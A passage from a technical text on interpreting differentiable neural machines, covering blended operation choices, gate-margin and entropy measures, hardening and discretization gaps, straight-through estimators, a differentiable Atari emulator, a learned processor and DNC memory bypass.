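Suppose the operands are 0.6 and 0.3, and the gate puts 5/6 of its weight on AND and 1/6 on ADD. The machine writes

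5/6 × 0.18 + 1/6 × 0.90 = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30

AND has the largest weight in the log, but alone it would have written 0.18, not 0.30. ADD supplied half of the result with only a fifth of AND's weight. SUB would have given exactly 0.30, although it had no weight. Someone who reads only the gates will record AND, and someone who reads only the values may well record SUB, but the step ran a blend of AND and ADD.

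### Blends and coincidences

This example contains two ambiguities. In a *blend*, several operations contribute to the value. In a *coincidence*, different operations would give the same value on these operands, as SUB, XOR and SHR all do on 0.6 and 0.3.

Even when the gate puts all its weight on one operation, the result can mislead if another operation happens to give the same value. If the machine should have subtracted but chose SHR, it still wrote the correct value, 0.30, so checking the value won't reveal the mistake.

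The remedy is to try other operands. SUB and XOR agree whenever u is at least as large as v, so separating them takes a case where u is smaller. SHR agrees with both when v is half of u, and with XOR again when v is one and a half times u. With u = 0.2 and v = 0.9, SUB gives 0, XOR gives 0.7 and SHR gives 0.1. If the gate stays the same, the blend from the example gives 0.32, which matches no operation in the bank. But in many machines, including Silva's, the gate depends on the operands, so a tester who changes them has to hold the gate fixed or record it again.

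AND and MUL are the same function in this bank, so the machine's values are the same whichever one runs, and no choice of operands can tell them apart.

Coincidences in the training data can also produce blends. If u is at least as large as v in every training example, SUB and XOR give the same answers, so a gate split evenly between them has zero error. Shifting weight between the two doesn't change the error, so the gradient doesn't push the gate toward either one. Given u = 0.2 and v = 0.9, this machine writes 0.35, halfway between SUB's 0 and XOR's 0.7. Some training schemes add a penalty for split gates, which would make the gate settle on one operation, but it could just as easily be the wrong one. Running the whole bank over the training operands beforehand takes little compute and shows whether they distinguish the operations.

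### Four measurements

Let g₁ be the largest weight in the gate, g₂ the second largest, f₁ the result that the top operation gives on its own, and y the value the machine actually wrote. Four numbers describe how mixed the step was:

gate margin = g₁ − g₂

entropy H = −Σ g(k)·ln g(k), summed over the operations with non-zero weight

effective number of operations = exp(H)

output gap = |y − f₁|

The entropy is zero when one operation has all the weight and highest when all operations have equal weight. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The effective number expresses the same information more readably, since an even split over n operations gives exactly n.

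In the worked example, the margin is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. The entropy is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 nats, and the effective number is exp(0.45) = 1.57. The output gap is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12.

The margin, entropy and effective number depend only on the gate, while the output gap also depends on the operands. The measurements can therefore disagree. Here are four gates, all acting on 0.6 and 0.3:

| Gate | Value written | Top choice alone | Margin | Entropy | Effective number | Gap |
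|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND 5/6, ADD 1/6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| AND 17/24, the other seven 1/24 each | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 3.23 | 0.10 |
| AND 1/2, MUL 1/2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0 |
| SUB 0.65, AND 0.25, OR 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 2.36 | 0 |

The even split between AND and MUL has the worst possible margin but does no harm. The gate led by SUB also has a gap of zero, but only because AND happens to lower the result by 0.03 and OR raises it by the same amount. On the operands 0.2 and 0.9, that gate writes 0.135, whereas SUB alone gives 0. A gap of zero on one input is therefore weak evidence that the machine ran the top operation. The evidence is stronger if the gap stays at zero over many different operands.

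The gate's weights also depend on a *temperature* τ. The machine usually gives each operation a score, then divides the scores by τ before turning them into weights. Two scores that give weights in a ratio of 5 to 1 at τ = 1 give a ratio of 25 to 1 at τ = 0.5, which raises the margin from 0.67 to 0.92. At τ = 2, the margin falls to 0.38. Some training schemes lower the temperature during training, so a reported margin means little without the temperature at which the machine ran.

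### Why a large margin is not enough

The gap has a simple formula:

y − f₁ = Σ g(k)·(f(k) − f₁), summed over the losing operations

Each losing operation shifts the result by its weight times its distance from the winner's result. The margin contains no information about that distance.

In Silva's bank, no two results can differ by more than 1, so the gap between the machine's output and the top-weighted operation's result can never exceed the total weight on the other operations. Many useful banks have no such limit, and there the gap can be large even when one operation has nearly all the weight. If a gate puts 0.99 on subtraction and 0.01 on multiplication, the margin is 0.98. With inputs of 1,000 and 990 and no clipping, subtraction gives 10 and multiplication gives 990,000, so the machine writes about 9,910.

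The margin also leaves out every operation after the runner-up. The first two gates in the last table have the same margin, but the losing operations hold 17% of the weight in one and 29% in the other. With a margin of m in a bank of n operations, the losing operations can together hold up to (n − 1)(1 − m)/n of the weight, a limit that rises with n.

Even a small gap can change what the program does later. If the next instruction tests whether the stored number is above 0.25, the blended 0.30 passes and the 0.18 from AND does not. The two runs then take different branches and may have nothing in common after that.

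### Halfway between two branches

A branch is itself a choice that a machine can soften. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console as a program that gradients can pass through. The console runs fixed game code, so nobody trained its program, but its branch rule shows the difficulty well. The program counter holds the address of the next instruction. With a branch gate g between 0 and 1, the softened counter is

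counter = (1 − g)·(address if not taken) + g·(address if taken)

If the two addresses are 100 and 120 and the gate is half open, the counter becomes 110, which belongs to neither branch. Whatever is stored there was never meant to run at this point, and the address may even fall in the middle of an instruction. This makes averaging addresses riskier than averaging data, which still produces a number the program can use.

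Rounding the counter to the nearest address helps only when the gate value g is close to 0 or 1. For a jump of 20 addresses, g must be within 0.025 of either value, and for a jump of 100, within 0.005.

Maier and colleagues compute g by passing a relaxed processor flag f, a number between 0 and 1, through a sigmoid function with sharpness α. A flag of 0.625 with α = 6 gives g = 0.82, so the counter is 116.4. With α = 20, g is 0.993 and the counter rounds correctly to 120, but the gradient at that point is only about a seventh as large, which defeats the purpose of softening the branch. If the flag is 0.5, the gate value g is also 0.5 for any α.

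The emulator therefore uses the ordinary hard branch when it runs and the softened formula only to compute gradients. Its memory and screen exactly matched those of a reference emulator on all 64 games tested. However, the gradients are those of a slightly different machine from the one that ran.

### Several program lines at once

Interpreters that learn their programs can also avoid address 110 by keeping a weight for each program line instead of averaging the line numbers. With the half-open gate, the counter then has weight one half on line 100, one half on line 120 and none on line 110.

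Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, applied this idea to every variable. TerpreT, from Microsoft Research, is a language in which the user describes how a machine executes programs and leaves the program itself blank. A solver fills in the blank from examples of inputs and outputs. One of the four available solvers is gradient descent, and it stores a weight for every value that a variable could take. After an if-statement it combines the branches by

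weight of value y = Σ (weight of branch i) × (weight of y within branch i)

The same bookkeeping would record the worked example as 5/6 on 0.18 and 1/6 on 0.90, rather than as the misleading 0.30, so a reader of the trace would see that the step was a blend.

This improves inspection, but the solver stores the weights of each variable separately and treats the variables as independent. Suppose one branch sets two variables to 0, the other sets both to 1, and each branch has weight one half. The sum of the variables is even whichever branch ran, but the solver gives equal weight to all four combinations of 0 and 1. It therefore gives an odd sum a weight of one half, though neither branch can produce one. Storing the weights of whole combinations would fix this, but the number of combinations multiplies with every variable, and storing all of them amounts to trying every program.

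Gradient descent can also get stuck at a blend. Gaunt and colleagues showed this with a ring of K variables, each 0 or 1. They fixed one variable at 0 and required every neighbouring pair to have an even sum, so the only solution is all zeros. Now imagine that training has produced a stretch of ones. Between the zeros and the ones sits a variable with a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. If μ is the weight it puts on the value 1, the loss from its two pairs is

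−ln(1 − μ) − ln μ

which is smallest at μ = 0.5. Once the variable is there, each pair it belongs to is even with weight one half whatever the neighbour's value, so it gives the neighbours no reason to change either. Training has settled on a blend, and rounding it to 0 or 1 breaks one of the two constraints.

There are at least 2^((K−1)/2) such dead ends, and gradient descent does get stuck in them. From random starting points, plain gradient descent solved the ring every time with 4 variables, 53% of the time with 8, 14% with 16 and never with 32. Adding noise to the gradients and tuning the settings raised the best success rate with 32 variables to 70%, but nothing worked with 128.

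On twelve small programming tasks, such as adding two-bit numbers or finding an item in a linked list, gradient descent solved at most six, with many restarts and tuned settings. Sketch, a conventional program synthesis system that searches with a constraint solver, solved all twelve. Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had spare capacity. When building a NAND gate (an AND whose output is inverted), 36% of starts succeeded with the minimum of two gates and two wires, and 60% with three of each. However, the resulting program is larger than necessary, and someone then has to simplify it or read it as it is.

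Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, left much less for training to find. The programmer writes most of the program in Forth, a language built around stacks, and leaves gaps for the parts that are hard to specify. At each step the machine runs every command in the program on its current state S and averages the resulting states:

S ← c(1)·w₁(S) + c(2)·w₂(S) + … + c(n)·wₙ(S)

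Here w₁ to wₙ are the commands and c is the program counter, a list of weights over them. This is soft dispatch in which the program's lines are the operation bank and the counter is the gate, so the margin and the effective number apply unchanged. The machine can similarly fill a gap with a learned blend of a few permitted commands, such as "swap the top two items" and "do nothing".

The machine stores each digit as a list of weights over the possible digits, so a blend of 3 and 5 stays half 3 and half 5 rather than becoming 4. But it averages the stacks and the pointers to their top items separately, so after an undecided branch, a pointer from one branch can read contents left by the other. The intended path also loses more of its weight at each undecided branch, as happens along the DNC's blurred temporal links.

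Bošnjak and colleagues wrote the outline of a bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. They left the comparison and the swap for the machine to learn. Trained only on lists of two or three digits, the machine sorted lists of 64 perfectly. But when they trained it on lists of four, the better of two versions got only 21% of positions right on lists of 64. Sorting four digits takes 120 machine states, and training through that many was unstable.

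They also rounded the memory to discrete values during testing, and they credit this rounding for the machine's ability to handle inputs of any length. The perfect score is therefore good evidence about the rounded machine, but much weaker evidence of what the unrounded one would do over a long run.

### Programs blended from stored weights

A machine can also blend whole programs. An NTM or DNC keeps only data in its memory, while its procedure is fixed in the controller. A conventional computer stores programs in memory too, so Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, added a second memory whose rows hold matrices of network parameters, which they call programs. Each matrix converts the controller's internal result into the keys, strengths and gates that operate the data memory.

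Every stored program has its own key. At each step the machine produces a query, compares it with those keys as in content lookup, and obtains weights w(1) to w(P) for the P programs. The matrix it uses for that step is

W = w(1)·W₁ + w(2)·W₂ + … + w(P)·W_P

The stored programs are now blended before anything runs, so the result can be an action that none of them would take. Suppose one program would look up the key (1, 0) in the data memory and another would look up (0, 1). An even blend of the two looks up (0.5, 0.5). If the memory contains a row (1, 1), that row is now the best match, although neither program was meant to retrieve it. This is the same problem as with address 110, but it is harder to notice because there is no list of valid keys to check against.

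Le and colleagues plotted the program weights over time for machines with two stored programs. In the repeated-copy task, one program had most of the weight while the input arrived and the read head was idle. The machine then switched to the other program to read the sequence back, but the first contributed again when the head returned to the start. In the sorting task, the machine used the second program for much of the writing while the input arrived, and only the first during the output.

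The labels "wait" and "read" for these two programs are based only on when each was active. They do not explain the movement at the return to the start, where both programs contributed. Unlike AND or ADD, a stored matrix has no definition to look up, so we can use a trace of its weights to find when the machine changed its behaviour, but not what either program does.

The weights may also carry no information. If training moves the programs' keys close together, every query matches them about equally well, and the machine uses the same even mixture at every step. Le and colleagues call this program collapse. They discouraged it by penalizing similarity between keys, and reduced the penalty as training went on. Varying the weights helped in the recall task, where a version with a permanently even mixture learned less well.

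Storing four programs instead of one also cut the mean error on the bAbI reading puzzles from 9.7% to 5.6%, with the DNC as the underlying machine. But better accuracy doesn't show that each program had one job. In a separate experiment, the group tried to get the machine to use exactly one program for each of four tasks learned in turn, by replacing the soft weights with a nearly hard choice. The machine still lost much of its skill at earlier tasks.

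*Neurocoder* (2020) describes a later design whose memory rows store pieces of parameter matrices rather than complete programs. For each input, a controller assembles a new working program from these pieces. There is therefore no stored program to identify as the one that ran, but an observer can still record which pieces the controller used and how heavily.

### Whether learned modules specialise

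All of these readings are simpler if each part of a machine learns one job. Designers usually hope this will happen by itself when they train a network's modules together with the gate that weighs them.

The training objective doesn't require the machine to run a single operation. Suppose a machine should add 1 and 2, and its gate puts equal weight on two learned modules. If one returns 5 and the other returns 1, the average is 3, which is correct. The loss is zero even though neither module can add. This can't happen with a fixed bank of operations, because training changes only the choice among them.

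Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how far modules specialise on artificial tasks where the right division of labour is known. Each example comes with a label that selects one of several rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers. They compared four models:

- a single network with no modules
- a modular network whose gate depends on both the data and the label
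- a modular network whose gate depends only on the label
- a modular network whose gate always picks the module assigned to the rule, so that it specialises perfectly

The conditions were about as favourable as possible, with as many modules as rules, the label included in the input, and an unlimited supply of fresh training examples. Even so, the modular networks that had to learn their own gates often failed to specialise well or to focus on the relevant information. They did only slightly better than the single network. Perfect specialisation brought large gains on tasks with many rules but little gain on tasks with few, which suggests that ordinary training was missing out on useful specialisation.

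Mittal and colleagues illustrate a case in which one module was never active and a second handled two rules. This is worse for inspection than a visible blend, because the gate could put all its weight on the second module at every step, giving a margin of 1, an effective number of 1 and an output gap of zero. The trace would then look like one operation running repeatedly, even though the module was switching between two rules.

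These were small synthetic tasks, so we can't tell from the results how often the same thing happens in large networks. The results do show that an observer should test what a learned module computes under each rule before naming it.

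## Forcing hard choices and comparing the two runs

The most direct way to find out whether a blend mattered is to remove it and run the machine again. Hardening does this by replacing each weighted average with its most heavily weighted option. At each step, a hardened machine runs one operation, reads one location and writes to one location, so its trace looks like an ordinary program's. If its run matches the soft machine's, the blends made no difference on that input.

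### Running the machine twice

1. Record a trace of the ordinary soft run.
2. Start a second run with the same input, parameters and initial memory. At each step, let the controller compute its gates and weightings as usual, then set the largest weight in each to one and the others to zero.
3. Record the same signals.
4. Compare the operation chosen at each step, the state after each step and the final answer. Note the first step at which each of them differs.

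In a DNC, a weighting can sum to less than one, and the missing weight then counts as the option of leaving the memory unchanged. A write with a total weight of 0.05 should therefore become no write, because hardening would otherwise turn it into a full write.

In the invented four-step log from earlier, the soft machine returned 0.22 and 0.61 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. The hardened machine writes 0.8 in full, reads one row at a time and returns both values correctly. Both runs make the same choices in the same order, so the log describes a correct procedure that the soft machine carries out inaccurately.

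A hardened machine computes each choice from its own state, so one early difference can change everything that follows. To find where the two runs start to diverge, an observer can restore the soft run's recorded state before each step, harden only that step, and measure the gap between the two outputs. If all these gaps are tiny but the two full runs end far apart, small errors have built up. If one gap is large, that step is worth examining.

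### What the disagreements mean

| Operations chosen | States | Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The top choices are the program that ran on this input |
| Same | Drift apart | Same | Losing options leak into the values, but not enough to matter yet |
| Same | Drift apart | Right only in the hardened run | The soft machine blurs a correct program |
| Same at first, then different | Drift apart before the choices do | Often different | Leakage has pushed a later choice over a threshold |
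| Different | Same | Same | The options coincide on these values, as AND and MUL always do in Silva's bank |
| Different | Different | Same | There are two routes to one answer, or the answer is too coarse to show the difference |
| Same or different | Jump apart where a gate is split | Right only in the soft run | The blend was the program |

Two programs can take different steps to the same answer and both be correct. In one experiment, Silva trained the learned processor on more efficient programs that reach the same final state as a standard program. Sometimes the processor's operations differed from the standard program's at every step, yet it made no mistakes.

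The last row is the most awkward, because hardening then destroys the thing it was supposed to reveal. Suppose a gate in Silva's bank puts half its weight on ADD and half on SUB. With operands 0.6 and 0.3, the machine writes

1/2 × 0.90 + 1/2 × 0.30 = 0.60

which is the first operand. This works whenever the second operand is no larger than the first and their sum is at most 1. The machine has learned to copy a number, and neither ADD nor SUB does that. The hardened machine writes 0.90 or 0.30, depending on how it breaks the tie.

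A discrete program may still exist despite this failure. OR returns the larger operand, so it would also have copied the number, although it had no weight in the gate. Other blends have no single-instruction equivalent. An even split between OR and SHR, under the same condition on the operands, writes three quarters of the first operand, which takes a discrete program three instructions: halve the number, halve the result, and add the two.

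### Networks built to be hardened

Engineers have to harden *logic gate networks* before using them. Each neuron combines two values from the previous layer using one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two bits. During training, it uses soft dispatch, a weighted mix of all 16, with formulas that also accept fractions, such as a·b for AND. Hardening keeps only the most heavily weighted function in each neuron. The finished network consists only of logic gates, so it runs very efficiently on digital hardware. The difference in accuracy between the soft and hard versions is called the *discretization gap*.

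Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this gap on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Hardening lowered a standard network's accuracy by about 3%, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. Training had left 49.81% of the neurons without a settled function, meaning that their choice of gate was still about as uncertain as an untrained neuron's. Most of these neurons were in the early layers. The gap was small on easier data, such as handwritten digits.

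Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved that hardening can be unsafe even when every gate has settled. A soft network can be as accurate as any soft network could be, with every gate arbitrarily close to a single choice, while its hardened version remains worse than the best hard network by a fixed amount.

A simple case (not the one in the proof) makes this plausible. Suppose the right output is 1, and the network adds up the outputs of 1,000 neurons. Each neuron puts 0.999 of its weight on the function that always returns 0 and 0.001 on the function that always returns 1. The soft sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, the right output, and every gate margin is 0.998. Hardening changes every neuron's output to 0, so the sum becomes 0. A correct hard network exists and needs only one neuron that returns 1.

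A small discretization gap only means that the hard network is about as good as the soft one it came from. A different choice of gates might still be better than both.

Gerlach also tested what predicts the damage. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, he hardened one gate at a time, left the rest soft and measured the change in loss. A gate's entropy had little to do with it. A much better predictor was

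score = average of (∂loss/∂a)·(a_top − a)

where a is the neuron's soft output, a_top is what its top function returns alone, and the average runs over training examples. The second factor is the output gap with its sign, and the first factor is how sensitive the final loss is to that neuron. So the score takes account of what the rest of the network does with the error, which entropy can't. It usually got the direction of the change right as well.

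The same score worked badly for choosing a replacement function for the neuron. It is a linear estimate, and swapping functions can change the output too much for that estimate to be accurate. The score is still useful in inspection for ranking gates before hardening them one by one, and it takes little extra computation because ordinary training already computes the gradients.

### The straight-through estimator

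The obvious way to avoid a gap is to make hard choices during training too. As the read example at the start showed, a hard choice gives gradient descent nothing to work with. The *straight-through estimator* gets around this by using one value to run the machine and another to compute the gradient:

output = soft + stop(hard − soft)

The function `stop` returns its argument unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats the result as a constant. The two soft terms cancel when the machine runs, so the output is the hard value, but only the first soft term contributes to the gradient during training.

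With weights of 5/6 on AND and 1/6 on ADD, and inputs of 0.6 and 0.3, the gate has a soft value of 0.30 and a hard value of 0.18. The machine writes the hard value. If the right answer is 0.90, training uses the gradient of the soft value to shift weight toward ADD, since that would raise the result. The output stays at 0.18 until ADD has the larger weight, then jumps to 0.90.

If the right answer is 0.30, the soft machine already produces it by blending AND and ADD, but the machine with hard choices has to pick one and output 0.18 or 0.90. Training can then alternate between AND and ADD unless it finds SUB. This makes training harder, but it helps the inspector because the program can no longer be a blend of operations.

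Yousefi and colleagues combined the estimator with random noise. At each training step, they added noise to the score of every function in a neuron and ran only the function with the highest resulting score. This reduced the discretization gap by 98% and left no undecided neurons. Noise alone shrank the gap, and the hard choices shrank it further but slightly slowed convergence.

Their explanation is that noise favours flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. But the supporting formula drops terms of order 1/τ³, which are not small at temperatures around 0.25, where training was fastest. The measured improvement is better supported than the theory, though the evidence comes mainly from one dataset.

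### A games console with two kinds of run

Maier and colleagues applied the straight-through estimator to a whole computer, their differentiable Atari 2600. They wanted a complicated but completely understood machine on which people could check methods for explaining neural networks. In 2017, Jonas and Kording had tried standard neuroscience methods on the console's type of processor. They found structure that looked meaningful but didn't recover how the processor is organized.

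The emulator runs on hard values and softens only its gradients, so one step from the same state gives the same next state in its differentiable and hard modes. By induction, the whole runs agree at any temperature. Rounding errors can't make them differ, because all the values are whole numbers small enough for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic to represent exactly. Agreement between the two modes is therefore no evidence that the averages are harmless, since the averages never affect the run and the modes would agree whatever the averages were.

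The averages do affect the gradient, and Maier and colleagues checked the gradient on a live scene from Space Invaders. Pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right, yet the naive gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero at every pixel, as if the joystick had no effect.

The derivative is zero because the cannon's position is a whole-number column, so a tiny nudge to the joystick signal changes neither the column nor the screen. The straight-through rule for selections doesn't help. Once the emulator has recorded which object owns a pixel, gradients can pass to that object's colour and shape, but not to the index that sets where it is drawn.

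The group fixes this by letting the gradient calculation draw the cannon at fractional columns. A cannon at column 10.3 would have 0.7 of its brightness at column 10 and 0.3 at column 11, so a small move changes both. With this fix, the whole gradient for a push to the right fell on the cannon. For the reverse question of which direction moves the cannon right, the calculation gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

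The group acknowledges that it demonstrated this on one scene, but the warning applies to any machine that makes hard choices. A gradient of zero can mean that an input has no effect, or that its effect passes through a choice that small changes to the input don't alter. Rerunning the program with the joystick pushed would show which is true.

### How far a soft run can stray

Maier and colleagues also considered a fully relaxed emulator, which drops the straight-through estimator and really does run on its averages. They proved a limit on how far it can stray from the hard machine. After a single step from the same state, no value differs by more than

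C·[(n − 1)·exp(−Δ/τ) + exp(−α·m) + R·exp(−1/τ)]

Here C is a constant set by the range of the machine's values. Each of the three terms covers one place where the machine averages.

The dispatch term, (n − 1)·exp(−Δ/τ), covers the choice among n operations. Each operation has a score, and Δ is the smallest gap between the highest and second-highest scores at any step of the run. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ and taking exponentials gives each of the n − 1 lower-scoring operations at most exp(−Δ/τ) of the weight. With 8 operations and a gap of 5, the term is 7 × exp(−5) = 0.047 at a temperature of 1 and 7 × exp(−10) = 0.0003 at a temperature of 0.5.

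The branch term, exp(−α·m), covers jumps. Here α is the sharpness from the softened branch rule, and m runs from 0 when the processor flag is one half (undecided) to 1 when it is exactly 0 or 1. With α = 6 and an exact flag, the wrong branch gets at most exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025 of the weight.

The read term, R·exp(−1/τ), covers R memory reads. A relaxed read also includes neighbouring addresses, with weights that fall by a factor of exp(−1/τ) per address. This term has no lead because different addresses are always at least 1 apart.

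These terms describe one step. In the next step the machine starts from a slightly wrong state, and its operations may enlarge the error. If a hard step can multiply a difference by at most G, the limit after t steps is the one-step limit times

(Gᵗ − 1)/(G − 1)

For G = 1.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 138,000, which turns the dispatch term of 0.0003 into about 44. In a machine whose values all lie between 0 and 1, two runs cannot differ by more than 1, so a limit of 44 is useless.

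A lower temperature fixes this example, since at τ = 0.27 the dispatch part of the limit falls below 0.01. But a growth factor of 1.1 is optimistic. SHL in Silva's bank doubles its operand and any error in it, so G is at least 2 and the factor for 100 steps is about 10³⁰. On the console, a flag that changes from 0 to 1 can move the program counter by more than a hundred addresses. The limit also depends on the smallest lead Δ in the run, which an observer can learn only by recording the run.

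The formula still shows which quantities matter. Doubling the lead has the same effect on the dispatch term as halving the temperature, and a long run needs a larger lead or a lower temperature. Real errors usually grow much more slowly than the limit allows, because clipping and halving operations shrink some of the errors that other operations enlarge.

### Rounding away the error

The console's values are whole numbers, so a much better guarantee is possible. If the machine rounds after every step and every error is below one half, rounding removes the error completely, so none accumulates.

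Maier and colleagues worked out when this holds for branches and reads. A jump covers at most 127 addresses, so the counter rounds to the right address if α is above about 5.5. A byte lies between 0 and 255, so a read rounds correctly if the temperature τ is at most about 0.144. With α = 6 and τ = 0.14, the relaxed emulator matched the hard one for 6,000 instructions on each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

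Just outside these limits, the results depended on the game. In 3,000-instruction runs of Space Invaders at τ = 0.14, the first difference came at instruction 1,216 with α = 5, at 879 with α = 3 and at 7 with α = 2. With α = 6, it came at instruction 803 at a temperature of 0.15 and at instruction 2 at 0.18. But Breakout ran correctly at 0.15, so testing only Breakout would have missed the failure in Space Invaders.

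The group recorded the first difference between the runs rather than comparing their final states, because the game resets much of its state on every frame, so a run that has gone wrong can later partly match the other run again. In a comparison video of a run just outside the safe limits, the game remained recognizable but a column of invaders was missing.

### A learned processor, soft and hard

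Silva's processor is a trained machine, unlike the Atari, whose program was fixed. Silva's study compares soft and hard runs more thoroughly than the other works discussed here. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and all its programs are synthetic.

The machine's state is a set of registers, each holding 16 numbers between 0 and 1 in the main version. An instruction names an operation, two source registers and a destination register. A recurrent controller with a small NTM-style memory processes the instruction. A two-layer network, the router, then takes the two operands, a signal from the controller and the name of the operation. It produces a gate over the eight operations. The machine writes the result to the destination register and leaves the others unchanged. Silva trained it on 3,000 programs of 10 to 60 instructions, with trace supervision on both the register values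 and the choice of operation.

The operation bank is fixed and identical to the reference interpreter's, so in a hard run of the main version without rounding, only the router's choice can go wrong. The router receives the correct choice as an input, so a perfect score means that the machine passes instructions through reliably over a long run, not that it can work out for itself which operation a task needs.

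With hard choices and no rounding, the main version reproduced the reference interpreter's register values exactly on programs of up to 1,000 instructions. Soft and hard runs chose the same operation on at least 99.9% of steps in every version tested, but their states still diverged, which comparing only the operations would not have shown. In the main version, the average difference between final registers was around 0.0001 up to about 600 instructions and reached 0.0004 at 1,000. In a version with 32 numbers per register, it rose from 0.0002 at 400 instructions to 0.055 at 700.

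The drift occurs because the gates start to spread their weight across operations. For about the first 400 instructions, they put nearly all of it on one operation. After that, the top choice usually stays the same, but the other operations contribute more to each soft value.

Silva also measured *calibration*, which is how well the weights match the machine's actual success rate. When a gate puts 90% of its weight on one operation, that operation should be right 90% of the time. Calibration worsened before accuracy did. In the version that rounds its values to eight bits, every operation except ADD was still 100% accurate at 1,000 instructions, but the calibration error for AND and SHL had grown to about 0.002, at least ten times its value at 100 instructions.

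This order is expected, because accuracy changes only when another operation becomes the top choice. Falling calibration is therefore an early but noisy warning. At 1,000 instructions, the main version without rounding had the lowest average gate margin, 0.964, although its register values were still exact. It sometimes chose a different operation from the one in the program, and Silva suspects that the substitute gave the same result.

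### Replay with the right reference

The eight-bit version raises a problem for any comparison of traces. Silva's replay runs the reference interpreter on the same program and compares the registers. The eight-bit machine looked rather poor by this measure. Only 56 to 74% of its runs, depending on program length, ended with every register value within 0.01 of the reference.

The reference used unrounded numbers, though. For AND on 0.6 and 0.3 it stores 0.18, while the machine rounds to the nearest multiple of 1/255 and stores 46/255 = 0.1804. This difference isn't an error, but it carries over into later steps. Silva therefore reran the reference with the same rounding after every write, a method he calls matched replay. The two then agreed exactly on every set of programs he checked. On unfamiliar tasks at unfamiliar lengths, the share of runs that passed rose from 52% to 100%.

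Matched replay separates the effect of rounding from errors in execution. The perfect agreement is unsurprising, because the machine and the reference share the same operations and rounding rule. Their results must match once the router picks the right operation every time. The agreement does confirm that nothing else in the machine interferes with the registers.

### Exact until step 494

The version with 32 numbers per register trained on programs of at most 40 instructions. Its hard runs matched the reference exactly on programs of up to 400 instructions. In longer programs, errors appeared at about step 494, whether the program had 500 instructions or 1,000. At 1,000 instructions, it chose the wrong operation on 3.2% of steps.

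The soft and hard runs still matched on at least 99.9% of their choices, so they made the same mistakes. Comparing them can't detect an error they share, and only replay against an independent reference exposed this one.

At 1,000 instructions, accuracy fell to 64.0% for MUL and 66.5% for SHR, while five of the eight operations stayed perfect. Silva attributes the drops to arithmetic that relies on carries and shifts. That explanation is doubtful because ADD in this bank has no carries, and SHL and AND both stayed perfect, although AND computes the same function as MUL.

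To find the cause, Silva retrained the machine with one change at a time.

| Change | Longest training program | Average final error at 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original machine) | 40 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Half the memory | 40 | 0 |
| Twice the memory | 40 | 0.0009 |
| Three times as much training | 40 | 0.07 |
| Longer programs | 80 | 0 |
| Longer programs | 160 | 0 |

He concludes that the short training programs caused the failure. The results only partly support this, since one machine trained on short programs also ran perfectly. Chance seems to decide whether a machine trained on short programs fails, and each row is a single training run. A tester who stopped at 400 instructions would have given the original machine a perfect score.

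### Without the labels, and without the opcode

Silva trained another copy of the main version without supervision on the choice of operation, so it learned only from the register values. On programs of 200 instructions, its final registers were off by 0.041 on average. Its top choice was the correct operation on 74.5% of steps, even though the router still received the operation's name as an input. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, such as AND in place of MUL, but a list of the machine's top choices would still be wrong on about one step in four, while the values looked roughly right.

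The harder test hid the operation's name, or opcode, so the machine had to infer the operation from the registers. The tasks included delayed copying and following pointers. On unfamiliar tasks and lengths, the average final error was 0.343 for the main version and 0.243 for the best version, which had a different kind of memory. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 if the correct values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A published trace of a pointer-following run looks far better, with the correct operation on 97.5% of steps, but Silva picked his example runs partly for their high gate agreement.

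Corrupting the inputs had a milder effect. Flipping bits and adding noise raised the final error to between 0.007 and 0.008 but barely changed the choice of operation, which is unsurprising because the opcode was still visible. A separate controller had to choose its own instructions to reach a target state. Its best version succeeded 34.8% of the time, even with a search procedure and a shortlist of promising instructions.

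## Testing whether the recorded operations produced the answer

In Silva's processor the registers are the output, so a correct record of the registers also accounts for the answer. A DNC's output has two sources. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, write it as

y = W_h·h + W_μ·μ + b

where h is the controller's output, μ is everything the read heads returned at this step, and W_h, W_μ and b are learned parameters. If the first term already settles the answer, the machine can write, look up and read in perfect order without the reads making any difference. The trace is then a correct record of the memory operations and a false explanation of the answer.

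### Controllers that bypass the memory

Franke and colleagues trained DNCs on the bAbI reading puzzles several times, with the same settings but different random starting parameters. To measure the memory's influence, they computed the output from the memory term alone and compared its accuracy with that of the full output. Runs that used the memory heavily did well, while in runs that failed to converge, the memory had almost no influence on finding the right answer.

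They suspect that the controller learns to do without memory reads because the first reads are mostly noise, while its direct path to the output provides a quick training signal. To counter this, they use *bypass dropout*, which randomly sets some of the controller's values on the direct path to zero during training. In a DNC without temporal links, this cut the mean error over five runs from 17.6% to 9.7%. Normalizing the machine's internal signals as well reduced it to 6.3%. In a recorded run of the improved machine, the write gate filtered out words such as articles and prepositions, and the memory had the most influence when an answer was due.

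The direct path is still there after training, though. The lower error suggests that more of these machines use their memory, but it doesn't show where any particular answer came from.

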